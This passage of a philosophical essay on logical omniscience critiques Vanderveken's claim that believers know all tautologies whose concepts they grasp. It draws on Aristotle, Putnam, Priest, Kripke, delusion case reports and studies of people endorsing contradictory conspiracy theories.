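An assignment can differ from reality on almost any fact, but it must satisfy what Vanderveken calls meaning postulates, constraints that come from the meanings of words. A mother, for example, is a female parent on every possible assignment. The logical words also keep their usual meanings, so "not P" is true on an assignment exactly when P isn't, and "P and Q" is true when both parts are.

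A pure tautology is a proposition that is true in every possible circumstance on every possible assignment. It is a pure tautology that Vanderveken's mother is a mother, because an assignment that made this false would violate the meaning of "mother". Vanderveken also counts it as a necessary truth that his mother was Gabrielle Louise Albertine Charron, since he treats parentage as essential. But this is not a pure tautology, because some possible assignments put another woman in her place. A stranger could believe that one of those assignments is correct.

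A pure contradiction is false in every circumstance on every assignment. Vanderveken compares the proposition that the biggest whale is a fish with the proposition that it both is and isn't a fish. Both are necessarily false, the first because whales are necessarily mammals. People used to believe the first, but he thinks nobody could believe the second. In the same way, someone who doesn't know that Cicero and Tullus are two names for one Roman can believe that Cicero isn't Tullus, but can't believe that Cicero isn't Cicero.

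We can now define belief. The chief's beliefs rule out some assignments and leave others. Write Belief(a) for the set of possible assignments compatible with everything agent a believes. Leaving out the moments of time that he also keeps track of, Vanderveken's definition is:

a believes P if and only if a has in mind every concept and attribute in P, and P is true on every assignment in Belief(a).

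If the chief is convinced that Smith's wife Julie killed him, only the second and third rows of the table remain. "Smith's murderer is Julie" is true in both, so the chief believes it. "Smith's murderer is mad" is true in one and false in the other, so the chief has no opinion on it.

This is Hintikka's definition with assignments in place of possible worlds and a new condition about what the agent has in mind. Using assignments means that the woman who thought that six packets at 17 euros each would cost 112 euros no longer has to believe everything. There can be an assignment on which they cost that much, provided that learning the number words doesn't commit her to the whole multiplication table. Under the new condition, someone who has never heard of janissaries has no beliefs about them, not even that Descartes either was or wasn't one.

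Hintikka had proposed admitting impossible worlds, which Vanderveken rejects as ad hoc. But an assignment on which whales are fish works much like an impossible world in which they are. Hintikka's proposal raised the question of which impossible worlds to admit, and Vanderveken in effect admits those consistent with the meanings of words, including "and", "or" and "not".

Vanderveken's favourite illustration is the completeness of arithmetic. A theory is complete if it can prove or refute every statement in its language, and Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Some people still hope that it is complete, which Vanderveken allows because some assignments count it among the complete theories. But he denies that anyone could believe it to be both complete and incomplete, because no assignment counts it as both.

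### From knowing the words to knowing the tautologies

Vanderveken's case for minimal omniscience takes up only a few sentences. With its steps spelled out, it goes like this:

1. An agent can have an attitude only if it has in mind every concept and attribute in its content.
2. Whoever has a concept or attribute in mind has learned its meaning, and so respects the meaning postulates for it.
3. So every assignment compatible with an agent's beliefs respects the meaning postulates, and there is always at least one such assignment.
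4. An agent believes any proposition whose concepts and attributes it has in mind and which is true on every assignment compatible with its beliefs.
5. A pure tautology is true on every assignment that respects the meaning postulates.
6. So an agent believes every pure tautology whose concepts and attributes it has in mind, and doesn't believe any pure contradiction.

The premise that at least one assignment is compatible with an agent's beliefs is needed only to rule out believing contradictions. If no assignment were compatible, the agent would believe everything it had the concepts for, including every tautology.

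In his earlier paper, Vanderveken defines being certain of something as believing it when it is in fact a tautology. The definition does not require the agent to feel confident or to be able to say why the tautology is true.

Vanderveken does argue for the first premise. Someone with no idea what a janissary is couldn't tell what would make it true that Descartes was one. Vanderveken reasons that an attitude whose conditions of satisfaction were entirely open would have no content, and so wouldn't be an attitude. This seems right about total ignorance, but it leaves open how well someone has to understand a word before she can have beliefs with it.

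Vanderveken supports the second premise by claiming that people internalize meaning postulates when they learn their language, since these postulates depend only on what words mean. Someone who hadn't internalized them, he says, couldn't express the concept. At most, this argument applies to agents who have a language. Vanderveken accepts that restriction, since he says that anyone who has an attitude, even an unconscious one, could in principle put it into words. The small child who looks for her cup behind the chair is a believer by Cherniak's standard, whatever words she knows, but Vanderveken's argument doesn't apply to her until she can talk about cups.

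Vanderveken's model assumes a good deal even about agents that can talk. To know that a tautology is *necessarily* true, an agent needs some idea of necessity, and Vanderveken stipulates that it has one. In his model, whoever has an attribute in mind also has in mind the attributes formed from it by adding necessity, time or belief. A two-year-old who can think that her mother is here can therefore think that her mother is necessarily here. The model also requires that whoever believes something believes that she believes it. Learning the words "mother" and "here" doesn't guarantee any of this.

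The third premise has a gap, because someone can be competent with every word she uses even if no assignment makes all her beliefs true. Suppose that over a school year a teacher notes which of two children is taller whenever she sees them side by side. She knows that if Ann is taller than Ben, then Ben isn't taller than Ann, and she never writes anything that breaks this rule. By July she has 26 notes and believes them all, but they form a ring in which each child is taller than the next and the last is taller than Ann. Any 25 of the notes could be true together, but no assignment that respects the meaning of "taller" makes all 26 true. It would be strange to conclude that the teacher doesn't know what "taller" means, since she respected its meaning in each note and only failed to compare all the notes with one another.

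The history of the model also suggests that this premise is a stipulation. In the 2005 version, Vanderveken made every assignment compatible with itself. This guarantees at least one compatible assignment, but it also makes the real assignment compatible with whatever people actually believe, so everything they believed would be true. He can't have intended this, because the same paper allows people to believe that whales are fish. By 2011 he had dropped the rule for belief and kept it for knowledge, where it is correct because nobody can know a falsehood. Nothing else in the model guaranteed a compatible assignment for belief, so he added that guarantee as a separate condition on models, with the comment "Agents are competent."

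Premise 4 is half of the definition of belief, and most of the conclusion comes from it.

### Which conclusions does everyone draw?

Vanderveken says that people overlook many of the consequences of their beliefs but always draw some. He picks out the ones they always draw with a relation called strong implication. P strongly implies Q when two conditions hold:

- every elementary proposition in Q is also in P
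- Q is true in every circumstance, and on every assignment, in which P is true.

If P strongly implies Q, whoever believes P also believes Q. For example, "it is Sunday and it is raining" strongly implies "it is raining", and P and "if P then Q" together strongly imply Q. But "it is raining" doesn't strongly imply "it is raining or Nebuchadnezzar is mortal", because the second sentence brings in Nebuchadnezzar. For Vanderveken, this keeps a contradiction from strongly implying everything, since the standard derivation needs the step from P to "P or Q".

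One odd effect is that A can strongly imply B even when "not B" doesn't strongly imply "not A". For example, "Ann is coming and Ben is coming" strongly implies "Ann is coming". If Ann isn't coming, then it is false that they both are, but "Ann isn't coming" doesn't strongly imply this, because it isn't about Ben.

Vanderveken claims that the relation is decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can settle in finitely many steps whether it holds. One first checks whether P contains all the elementary propositions in Q. One then supposes that P is true and Q false, and follows each way this could happen until all have led to a contradiction or one has survived. He also claims that the relation is finite, since a proposition strongly implies only finitely many others. "For all these reasons", he concludes, people know it *a priori*, without having to investigate the world.

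A finite number of beliefs can still be very large. Someone who believes each of ten unrelated elementary propositions also believes their conjunction. The truth table for these propositions has 1,024 rows. She believes every proposition built from all ten that is true in the row matching these beliefs, and such a proposition can be true or false in each of the other 1,023 rows. Vanderveken counts propositions as different when they are true in different rows, so this person has 2¹⁰²³ different beliefs about these ten matters, or roughly 9 × 10³⁰⁷. This isn't absurd in itself, because a belief needn't be stored separately in her memory. But she couldn't have acquired these beliefs by considering each one.

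The definition of belief commits Vanderveken to more than strong implication does. Suppose an agent a believes P and believes Q. Then P and Q are each true on every assignment in Belief(a), so "P and Q" is too. It contains only concepts she already has in mind, so she believes it. This step from believing two things separately to believing them together is called adjunction, and Vanderveken lists it among the laws of his logic.

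Now suppose that she believes P₁, …, Pₙ, that Q follows from them by a truth table, and that she has the concepts and attributes in Q in mind. P₁, …, Pₙ are all true on every assignment in Belief(a). Since "and", "or" and "not" follow their truth tables on each assignment, Q is also true on every assignment in Belief(a), and so she believes Q. Her beliefs therefore include every truth-functional consequence whose concepts and attributes she has in mind.

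This result holds even if the elementary propositions in Q don't appear in her other beliefs. If she believes that it is raining, and has Nebuchadnezzar and mortality in mind for some other reason, then she believes that it is raining or Nebuchadnezzar is mortal. Vanderveken stresses that his agents don't make all tautological inferences, since a conclusion may contain something new, but this exempts only agents who don't have the conclusion's concepts in mind.

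Vanderveken's model therefore allows only two explanations for why someone fails to believe a truth. She may lack one of the concepts in it, or she may not know which of several assignments is correct. The model omits the most common explanation, that she hasn't worked it out. The woman on her way to the pharmacy believes that it is shut if it is Sunday afternoon, and that it is Sunday afternoon. By Vanderveken's definition, she also believes that it is shut. By the same definition, Cherniak's Jones, who has proved that *a* = *b* and that *b* = *c* and is wondering about *a* and *c*, already believes that *a* = *c*.

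Vanderveken can't excuse the woman by saying that Sunday had slipped her mind. He counts people as having a concept in mind, even unconsciously, if they could express it in their language, and she could certainly say "Sunday". If he counted only the concepts she was conscious of, he could excuse her, but he would still have to explain similar failures by people who are conscious of all the relevant concepts.

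### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

A farmer has 11 named pigeons and a loft with 10 numbered holes. To think about where the birds are, she needs 22 concepts, one for each pigeon, one for each hole, and one for the relation of being *in* something. Any pigeon could be in any hole, so these concepts yield 11 × 10 = 110 elementary propositions, such as that Bertha is in hole 7.

We can write the proposition that if every pigeon is in some hole, then two pigeons are in the same one, using only the 110 elementary propositions and the words "if", "and" and "or". The first part lists ten alternatives for each of the 11 pigeons. The second part covers each of the 55 pairs of pigeons in each of the 10 holes, so it lists 550 alternatives, each combining two elementary propositions. The whole sentence mentions elementary propositions 1,210 times. With a short symbol for each one, it fits on a couple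 of pages.

This proposition is true however the assignments place the pigeons, so it is a pure tautology. The farmer has all 22 items in mind, so by Vanderveken's definition she believes the proposition, even if it has never occurred to her.

A truth table for 110 elementary propositions has 2¹¹⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³³. That is about a thousand times as many as the table for a hundred beliefs, which was already too long for anyone to use in checking those beliefs for consistency.

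Everybody knows that 11 pigeons won't fit into 10 holes without sharing, but they know it by counting. Counting works here because the example has a simple pattern, which someone handed the two pages of symbols might not spot. Vanderveken's farmer doesn't have to spot the pattern and needs only to have the 22 items in mind. The next case has no such pattern.

A woman is planning a wedding dinner for 40 guests at three large tables. She has a list of pairs of guests who can't stand each other, and she wants to seat each pair at separate tables. For each guest and each table, there is an elementary proposition that the guest sits at that table, which makes 120 in all. Let F be the proposition that every guest sits at one of the tables and no pair on her list shares a table. If no seating plan makes F true, then "not F" is a pure tautology, and she knows it.

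If there is a plan, then "not F" isn't a pure tautology. By one of Vanderveken's laws, when a proposition isn't a tautology, the fact that it isn't is itself tautological, so she knows that too. Either way, she knows whether the dinner is possible before she tries any seating arrangement, even with 400 or 4,000 guests. Computer scientists call this the graph colouring problem and count it, like testing beliefs for consistency, among the hardest problems in NP. Real hosts can spend a whole evening on it, and nobody would say that they don't understand the guests' names or the words "sits at".

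Chess is a problem for Vanderveken's inference from "decidable" to "known". It is decidable in the same sense, because it has finitely many positions and a long enough search would show whether White can always win. Nobody knows the answer, even though every player knows the rules. A procedure gives someone knowledge only if she, or somebody she can ask, can finish it.

Later, Vanderveken reasons in the opposite direction. He says that people know through linguistic competence which attitudes their other attitudes strongly commit them to, so the relation has to be decidable. This inference is more reasonable, because speakers who could always tell would need some mental procedure for doing so. But he assumes that they can always tell, which the seating plan makes doubtful.

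Vanderveken has one argument for this. He says that in understanding what would make a proposition true, we distinguish all the assignments on which it is true from the others. This could mean that for any particular assignment, someone who understands the proposition can tell whether it is true on that one. That is plausible even for the pigeons. If we tell the farmer where each bird is, she can go down the two pages with a pencil and confirm that the sentence is true. Or it could mean that she can tell whether it is true on all of them. Only the second would give her knowledge of the tautology, and it doesn't follow from the first. In the same way, anyone with some patience can check Goldbach's conjecture for a given even number, but she can't conclude from that whether it holds for all of them.

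### Two ways to save the claim

Vanderveken could make it harder to have a proposition in mind. At present, the agent needs only the concepts and attributes. He could require her to actually apply each attribute to the right concepts, for the whole proposition at once. Hardly anyone could do that for 110 elementary propositions. The farmer would then have no belief about the long sentence, and the host would have none about her 40 guests.

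This would cost him adjunction, since someone might manage to think P and manage to think Q without managing both together. It also wouldn't remove all the difficult cases, because short tautologies can be hard as well. Logicians know one as Peirce's law:

if ((if P then Q) then P), then P.

The statement contains only two elementary propositions, so its truth table has four rows. It is true in all four when "if" has its truth-table meaning. Most people can't see this at first, and even students who know what "if" means in their logic course still have to draw the table.

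The other defence uses a part of Vanderveken's existing theory. He counts two propositions as the same when they apply the same attributes to the same concepts and are true in the same circumstances on the same assignments. Pure tautologies are all true in every circumstance on every assignment, so any two that contain the same elementary propositions are the same proposition. Peirce's law, for example, is the proposition that P or not P, and Q or not Q. The long sentence about the pigeons expresses the proposition that Bertha is or isn't in hole 1, and is or isn't in hole 2, and so on for every pigeon and hole. The farmer surely believes that, if she believes such trivial things at all.

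On this view, she already knows the tautology and is only slow to recognize it in an unfamiliar form. She fails to know a fact about language, namely that these two pages of symbols express something she has always believed. Stalnaker has used a reply like this to defend the possible-worlds account of belief.

But Vanderveken can't easily use it, because his argument starts from competence with language. He says that people who express a tautology know that it is necessarily true "just by apprehending" its logical form. If a competent speaker can understand each word of a sentence and how the words fit together, and still not see that it expresses a tautology, then competence with language isn't enough to give her the knowledge his argument says she has.

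If the defence is right, the belief also has very little effect on what the agent does. Suppose no seating plan exists. According to the defence, the host believes the tautology, since it is only the proposition that each guest is or isn't at each table. Yet she spends the evening moving place cards about in the hope of finding a plan. Her belief that there is none doesn't stop her or help anyone predict what she will do. In that respect it is like beliefs under the assent theory, which Cherniak rejected.

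Without that defence, the model permits some mistakes and rules out others in a way that has little to do with how bad they are. It permits a customer to believe that six times 17 is 112, which she could correct with a pencil in a few seconds, but it doesn't permit a host to overlook that a dinner is impossible, even if a computer might take years to work that out. The difference arises because assignments can be wrong about what the number words apply to, but not about how "and", "or" and "not" combine.

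The argument from competence has some force in simple cases. If a man seemed to deny that his mother is a mother, we would wonder whether he knew the word. Checking every possibility for "it is raining or it isn't" takes hardly any more effort than understanding the sentence, so a person could hardly understand it without seeing that it is true. A more modest thesis would be that people recognize the tautologies they can check with the time and memory they have. As Cherniak said, to make that precise we would have to know which steps a person finds easy and how many she can take. Vanderveken's model can't contain this information, because a proposition is either true or false on any given assignment, and an agent in the model needs no effort to find out which.

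The ban on contradictions has the same problem. Suppose the host overlooks a name on her list and tells the caterer she has found a seating plan. If no such plan exists, her claim is a pure contradiction. Vanderveken's account then implies that she doesn't believe it, even though she is acting on it by printing the place cards.

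## Can anyone believe a contradiction?

Vanderveken says that nobody can believe a pure contradiction. But people can get into several kinds of trouble with contradictions, and an argument that rules out one kind may not affect the others. Take a woman who wants to visit an island by ferry. She could be in any of four states:

- She has a *contradictory belief* if she believes, as a single thought, that the ferry runs on Sundays and doesn't run on Sundays.
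- She has *opposed beliefs* if she believes that it runs on Sundays, because she remembers an old timetable, and also believes that it doesn't, because a neighbour told her so. She may never have thought of the two together.
- She has a *hidden conflict* if she believes that every ferry to the island stops at the lighthouse, that nothing stops at the lighthouse on Sundays, and that a ferry goes to the island on Sundays. These can't all be true, but she would have to work that out.
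- She has *total belief* if she believes everything, like the fully credulous reasoner.

Suppose she starts with the hidden conflict. If she infers from her first two beliefs that no ferry goes to the island on Sundays, she has opposed beliefs. If she then combines those by adjunction, she has a contradictory belief, and in an explosive logic everything follows from that. Hintikka's ideal reasoner has already taken all these steps, so the four states are the same in his model. Real people don't take all of them, and often don't take even the first.

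### The road to Megara

Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, argued that nobody can have opposed beliefs. In the fourth book, known as Gamma, he looks for the most certain principle of all, one that nobody can be mistaken about and that anyone who understands anything must already have. He settles on the principle that the same attribute can't belong and not belong to the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. (A door that is red on one side and white on the other doesn't violate it.) Some people thought that Heraclitus had denied this, and Aristotle answers that a man doesn't necessarily believe what he says. The philosopher Jonathan Lear calls this move "brave and seemingly reckless". Aristotle's argument for it is short:

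1. Contrary attributes can't belong to the same subject at the same time.
2. Believing that something is so and believing that it isn't are contrary attributes of the believer.
3. So nobody can have both beliefs at the same time.

The problem is in the second step. Nobody can both believe and not believe that the ferry runs on Sundays, but believing that it *doesn't* run is different from not believing that it does. Aristotle confuses the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction*. A person could believe both that the ferry runs and that it doesn't, just as a shelf can hold two timetables that contradict each other.

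The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz raised a related objection early in the twentieth century. According to Tarnowski (2020), in *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?*, he argued that only the things people believe can contradict each other, because states of mind are neither true nor false. Two states of mind might still exclude each other for some other reason, but psychologists would have to discover such a reason.

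Aristotle gives a better argument in the next chapter. He grants that nobody can prove his principle, since any proof would rely on it, but thinks he can refute an opponent who is willing to say something. An opponent who says "man" and means a two-footed animal has already picked out one thing and excluded another. Aristotle compares an opponent who won't say anything to a vegetable. But even a silent opponent has to act. Aristotle asks why such a man walks to Megara when he thinks he ought to, instead of staying at home, and why he doesn't walk into a well or over a precipice. Evidently the man doesn't think that falling in is equally good and not good.

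This argument is close to Cherniak's objection to the assent theory, that no action would fit the man's beliefs better than any other. But it works only against an opponent who contradicts himself about everything, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes is the opponent Aristotle assumes he has. Someone who thinks that a dead king both was and wasn't a god can still walk safely to Megara. So the argument from action counts against total belief but leaves the other three states possible.

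The man could reply that he only acts *as if* he thought it better to avoid the well. He would then have to explain how acting as if he believed this differs from believing it. On Cherniak's view there may be little difference, since whatever makes him avoid the well functions as a belief.

### Putnam's smaller principle

Hilary Putnam (1978), in *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth*, defends a much weaker principle than Aristotle's. His Minimal Principle of Contradiction is that not every statement is both true and false. He was arguing against Quine's view, which he had once shared, that we could have good reason to give up any statement.

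The best evidence for that view came from geometry. Before Einstein, most scientists couldn't imagine any experience that would make it reasonable to abandon Euclid's geometry as a description of actual space. Then general relativity gave them a reason. So it means little that we can't imagine giving up a principle today, because somebody may invent a theory that changes our minds. Putnam replies that no new theory could surprise us in this case, because we already know what it would have to be. It would consist of every statement together with its negation. According to it, the earth is round and isn't round, and a hand has five fingers, doesn't have five fingers, has seven, and doesn't have seven.

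The theory even makes predictions of a sort. Putnam took out a box and asked his audience to suppose he had predicted that the sheet of paper inside was both red and not red. He didn't mean that only one side was red or that the colour changed with the angle. If he had predicted a shade of red that none of them had ever seen, they would have known how to check. They couldn't check his actual prediction, according to Putnam, because they already knew it couldn't come true. Someone could also say "every statement is both true and false" and refuse to conclude anything about the paper, but Putnam thinks this person wouldn't mean by those words anything like what the rest of us mean.

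In a note from February 1977, Putnam withdrew his conclusion because people might give up the ordinary notions of truth and falsity, as some mathematicians have proposed. By December he had decided that this possibility didn't vindicate Quine, and he added an example that doesn't mention truth. His "Absolutely Inconsistent Rule" allows anyone to infer anything, from any premises or from none. He says it could never be rational to accept this rule, whatever else we revise. The rule is more useful than the original principle for an account of minimal rationality, because even a toddler who has no notion of truth doesn't infer everything from everything.

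Putnam is asking what it could be *rational* to accept, and he leaves open that something other than reasoning might cause people to accept a contradiction. Aristotle's traveller fills this gap for total belief, because a man who accepted everything would have as much reason to walk into the well as to avoid it. Write B(P) for "the agent believes P". The two claims about belief are then:

Aristotle: there is no P for which both B(P) and B(not P).

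The weaker claim: there is some P for which B(P) is false.

Aristotle's claim that nobody believes both P and not-P implies the weaker claim that nobody believes everything, since anyone who believed everything would believe both. The woman with two opposed beliefs about the ferry refutes Aristotle's claim but not the weaker one, which only a person who believed everything would refute. The weaker claim also doesn't depend on which logic is correct, so people who disagree about explosion can agree on it.

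### The man in the doorway

In *What's So Bad About Contradictions?*, Graham Priest says he believes some contradictions, but thinks it would be irrational to believe all of them, since he would then have to believe that he is a fried egg. His best-known example is the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, things are as it describes, so it isn't true. If it isn't true, things are again as it describes, so it is true. Most logicians look for a mistake in this reasoning, but Priest concludes that the sentence is both true and false.

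He also describes walking out of a room, at the instant his centre of gravity is exactly in line with the door's. By symmetry, he can't be just in the room or just not in it, so he must be both or neither. But if he is neither, then he is not in the room and also not not in it, which is another contradiction.

Priest avoids believing everything by using a logic in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. Let P be both true and false, and let Q be only false. Then P and not-P are both true, but Q isn't, so Q doesn't follow from them. He points out that logicians long did without explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies everything. He doesn't find it in Aristotle's logic or in what survives of the Stoics', and the earliest defender he knows of is William of Soissons in twelfth-century Paris. Priest is still wary of contradictions. The blog Love of All Wisdom (2010)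 quotes him as calling them "a priori improbable" and inconsistency "a rational black mark".

Priest told 3:AM Magazine that how people actually think is a question for psychologists, not one he works on. But his own case is psychological evidence. He has defended his contradictions in print since the 1970s, and he draws some conclusions from them while declining to draw others. The only reason to deny that he believes them is that they are contradictions, and that assumes no one can believe a contradiction. Quine would have suspected that Priest means something unusual by "not". Priest answers that logicians with rival accounts of what follows from what are still discussing the same subject, just as physicists with rival accounts of motion are.

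A defender of Aristotle can develop this suspicion further, though. People normally rule something out by saying that it isn't so, but Priest can't rely on this, because he might accept that it is so as well. Brouwer's *A Paradox of Rejection* explains that philosophers who believe in true contradictions therefore need a separate attitude of rejection, which is like answering "no" to a question. They disagree with someone by rejecting what she accepts. Priest accepts that the Liar is true and that it is false, but he rejects neither claim. So perhaps Aristotle should have said that nobody can accept and reject the same thing. According to Brouwer, Priest once held this view himself but has since backed away from it.

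Brouwer thinks that accepting and rejecting the same thing is always irrational but perfectly possible, since a confused person could accept it by one train of thought, reject it by another and not notice. He also describes a proposition that causes trouble for someone who isn't confused at all and always knows what she accepts and rejects. Call it R:

I reject R.

If she accepts R, she accepts that she rejects it, and since she is right about her own attitudes, she does reject it. If she rejects R, she knows that she does, so she accepts that she rejects R, which means she accepts R. If she does neither, she knows that too, so she rejects the claim that she rejects R. That claim is R, so she rejects R, and the second case applies. In every case, she both accepts and rejects R. So either someone can accept and reject the same thing, or nobody could be completely aware of her own attitudes.

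Priest's case is good evidence that someone can believe a contradiction, but it is no evidence that anyone could believe everything. The minimum requirement is that there are things the agent doesn't accept, and merely having no opinion about trains would hardly be enough. The requirement can't be one more belief, such as the belief that not everything is true, because the fully credulous reasoner believes that too, and an infant presumably doesn't.

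Aristotle suggests a better standard when he concludes that people make unqualified judgements, "if not about all things, still about what is better and worse". Suppose a caretaker should lock a room if nobody is in it and leave it open otherwise. Priest is standing in the doorway, and she believes that he is both in the room and not in it. She can't use this belief to decide whether to lock the door, but she can still decide what to have for lunch. A contradiction leaves her without guidance on the matter it concerns. She would stop being a believer only if she believed contradictions about nearly everything she had to decide, and it doesn't seem possible to say exactly how many that would be.

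### Pierre, and a woman with an umbrella

Priest knows that he is contradicting himself, but Saul Kripke's "A Puzzle About Belief" (1979) describes a man, Pierre, who can't find out by reasoning that he is. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a beautiful city called Londres and comes to believe what he would express as "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, where he learns English from his neighbours without a dictionary. He now says "London is not pretty", but he hasn't changed his mind about Londres, because he doesn't realize that it is London. If we translate his French and take his English at face value, he believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't.

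Even if Pierre were a brilliant logician, he would need a fact about geography to discover his error. In a line that Tarnowski quotes, Kripke says that "no amount of pure logic or semantic introspection suffices" to show it to him. Whether Pierre has opposed beliefs depends on how we count beliefs. If we count them by the city they are about, however the believer thinks of it, then Pierre believes of one city both that it is pretty and that it isn't. If we count them by concepts, as Vanderveken does, then Pierre has two concepts of London and his beliefs are consistent. Pierre makes no logical mistake on either count, so his case is a problem for the claim that nobody can have opposed beliefs, but not for any claim about how well a believer must reason.

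Ruth Barcan Marcus held that nobody can believe anything impossible. She took a belief to be a disposition to act as if some state of affairs obtained, whether or not it does. As Tarnowski reconstructs her argument, nobody could act as if it were raining and not raining, because there is no such state of affairs for the behaviour to fit. On her view, people who think they believe an impossibility only claim to believe it.

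This gives the wrong result for the woman who worked out that six packets at 17 euros each would cost 112 euros. She might well count out 112 euros before going to the till. Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a similar mistake, 13 × 13 = 196 (the answer is 169). He was tempted to say that no one could believe it, but then reflected that he could say "I believe it" and act accordingly. Marcus took him to be distinguishing believing from claiming to believe. Tarnowski finds that distinction dogmatic, because someone who identifies beliefs with dispositions to act should count a sincere claim as part of the evidence for the belief.

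His main objection concerns opposed beliefs. Believing that it isn't raining can't just be a matter of not acting as if it were raining, because then everyone with no opinion about the weather would believe that it was dry. Each belief must have its own pattern of behaviour, and one person could show both patterns. For example, a woman might take an umbrella to work because she heard rain on the roof, and hang out her washing on the way because the forecast said it would be dry. Marcus's argument is more persuasive about a single contradictory belief, because it is hard to say what this woman would do differently if she believed, as one thought, that it was raining and not raining.

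### Seeing the conflict and keeping the beliefs

Someone could accept all these cases and still deny that anyone can hold two beliefs she *knows* to be inconsistent. The logician Wilfrid Hodges wrote in his textbook *Logic* (1977) that nobody can believe two such things "fully and without reservation". The usual reason given is that our minds aim at true beliefs, so once we see that two beliefs can't both be true, we have to drop one of them, whether we want to or not.

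Tarnowski argues that this reasoning is circular. It needs the premise that anyone who learns that P is false stops believing P. But anyone who learns that P is false now believes not-P, so the premise already rules out believing both P and not-P. We would have to observe people to find out whether the premise is true.

Tarnowski's most striking evidence comes from patients with Cotard's delusion, who may be convinced that they are dead or don't exist. Nishio and Mori (2012) reported on a man who developed it after a stroke. He said that his doctor would be giving him a death certificate and that he had to take it to the city office early the next week. When his doctor asked whether a dead man could speak, he saw that his claim defied logic but couldn't change his mind. He apparently believed that he was speaking, that he was dead and that the dead don't speak. Any two of these could be true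 together, so the conflict was hidden at first, but he kept all three beliefs after the doctor's question exposed it.

Some philosophers who think that believers must be consistent say that such a patient only imagines he is dead and mistakes this for a belief. Others say that he means something different by "dead". Tarnowski objects that patients with this delusion often use the word normally. One woman who thought she was dead said she knew her grandmother was dead because her grandmother's eyes were closed and she wasn't moving. To treat such patients as consistent, an interpreter would have to say that they switch to another meaning, or another logic, only when they talk about their own deaths. Tarnowski thinks it more fruitful to accept that they believe something absurd and look for the cause. Otherwise, he says, we keep asking how someone could *rationally* believe it, and each answer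 meets a new counterexample.

This seems right about the man with the certificate. He had made plans based on his belief, which is hard to explain if he was merely imagining things. But this is only one case, and we can't tell from a short report how firmly he held each of the three beliefs when the doctor asked. Tarnowski also thinks that people can believe contradictions without brain damage. He cites the anthropologist Peter Rudiak-Gould, who found that people in the Marshall Islands described their past both as an idyll that the colonizers destroyed and as a time of war and barbarity that the colonizers' Christianity ended. They could see that the two accounts conflicted but kept both.

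Tarnowski also doubts that we need to assume people are rational at all to say what they believe, but his own examples don't support that. We understand the patient's plan only because he had worked out that the dead need certificates and that certificates go to the city office. Tarnowski himself says that people with delusions reason correctly in many other areas, so they easily meet Cherniak's minimum even though they violate Aristotle's principle.

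### Dead and alive

Ordinary people do something similar in experiments, but the conflicts in their beliefs are usually hidden. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis player Björn Borg reached the 1981 Wimbledon final, and to rank four outcomes from most to least likely. "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" received an average rank of 2.2, ahead of "Borg will lose the first set" at 2.7. The first outcome can't be more likely than the second, because whenever the first happens, the second happens too. But the ranking conflicts with people's other beliefs only if they also accept this rule of probability and apply it here. They could give the ranking without believing that one outcome was both more likely and not more likely than the other.

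Peter Wason (1969) tried harder to make participants who had failed his card task see their error. He first questioned them about what the hidden sides could show. If that didn't work, he had them turn the cards over, and finally he told them they were wrong. Tarnowski reports that 12 per cent never changed their answer. This hidden conflict persisted even after Wason pointed it out, so it is harder to dismiss as a slip. It still isn't a contradictory belief, because these people denied there was any conflict.

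The best-known evidence for opposed beliefs concerns conspiracy theories. In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Wood, Douglas and Sutton surveyed 137 people about Princess Diana. The more respondents believed she had faked her own death, the more they believed that someone had murdered her. In a second survey, of 102 people, the more respondents believed that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound, the more they believed he was still alive. Researchers have replicated the pattern many times and commonly take it to show that people believe blatant inconsistencies.

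Such correlations don't show that anyone believes both theories. Imagine ten people who rate each theory about Diana from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), with 4 as the midpoint:

| | Someone murdered her | She faked her death |
|---|---|---|
| Six people who think it was an accident | 1 | 1 |
| Two who suspect murder | 5 | 3 |
| Two who suspect that she is alive | 3 | 5 |

Nobody here leans towards both theories. But the correlation between the two columns is still high, about 0.69, because the six people who believe the official account gave both theories the lowest ratings. Among the four doubters alone, the correlation is −1, so the more they believe one theory, the less they believe the other.

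Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, had already criticized the 2012 study, and a large set of new surveys then tested this explanation. *Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues, 2023) reports four preregistered studies with 7,641 adults and 28 sets of contradictory theories. All four found the positive correlation, but it came mostly from people who believed the official account. Among those who didn't, the correlation varied from one set of theories to another, and the pooled correlation was negative, particularly for theories about whether someone was dead or alive. Van Prooijen told the Association for Psychological Science that some people do believe both theories, but that they are "the exceptions, not the rule".

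A later preprint, *Still Very Much Dead and Alive*, criticises earlier measures of incoherence and reanalyses eight studies with 8,590 participants. It uses a stricter definition of incompatible theories and a rule from probability theory, that the probabilities of two incompatible theories can't add up to more than 1. Someone who thought each theory about Diana 60 per cent likely would break this rule. But she might not flatly believe either of them, so a person can be incoherent in this sense without being in any of the four states.

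Even the exceptions may not have contradictory beliefs. Someone who agrees with both theories may only mean that the official story is a lie. If she does believe both, she has opposed beliefs, or a hidden conflict if she hasn't realized that a murdered woman can't be living in hiding. A researcher would have to ask her directly whether Diana is dead *and* alive to find out whether she believes it, because separate ratings of the two theories can't show how she would answer.

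## Can someone understand a simple logical truth and reject it?

In his 2007 book *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, Timothy Williamson argues that someone could understand "Every vixen is a vixen" as well as anybody does and still reject it. (A vixen is a female fox.) This conflicts with Vanderveken's claim that people know the tautologies they can think of, a claim that is most plausible for very short tautologies like this one.

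The principle he attacks concerns a given sentence S:

Necessarily, anyone who understands S assents to it.

*Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, lists two principles related to this one, that anyone who understands S knows it and that anyone who understands S is justified in believing it. Williamson thinks all three are false for every sentence S. If he is right, Vanderveken can't infer from someone's having learned a word that she accepts whatever is true because of the word's meaning.

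### Peter and Stephen

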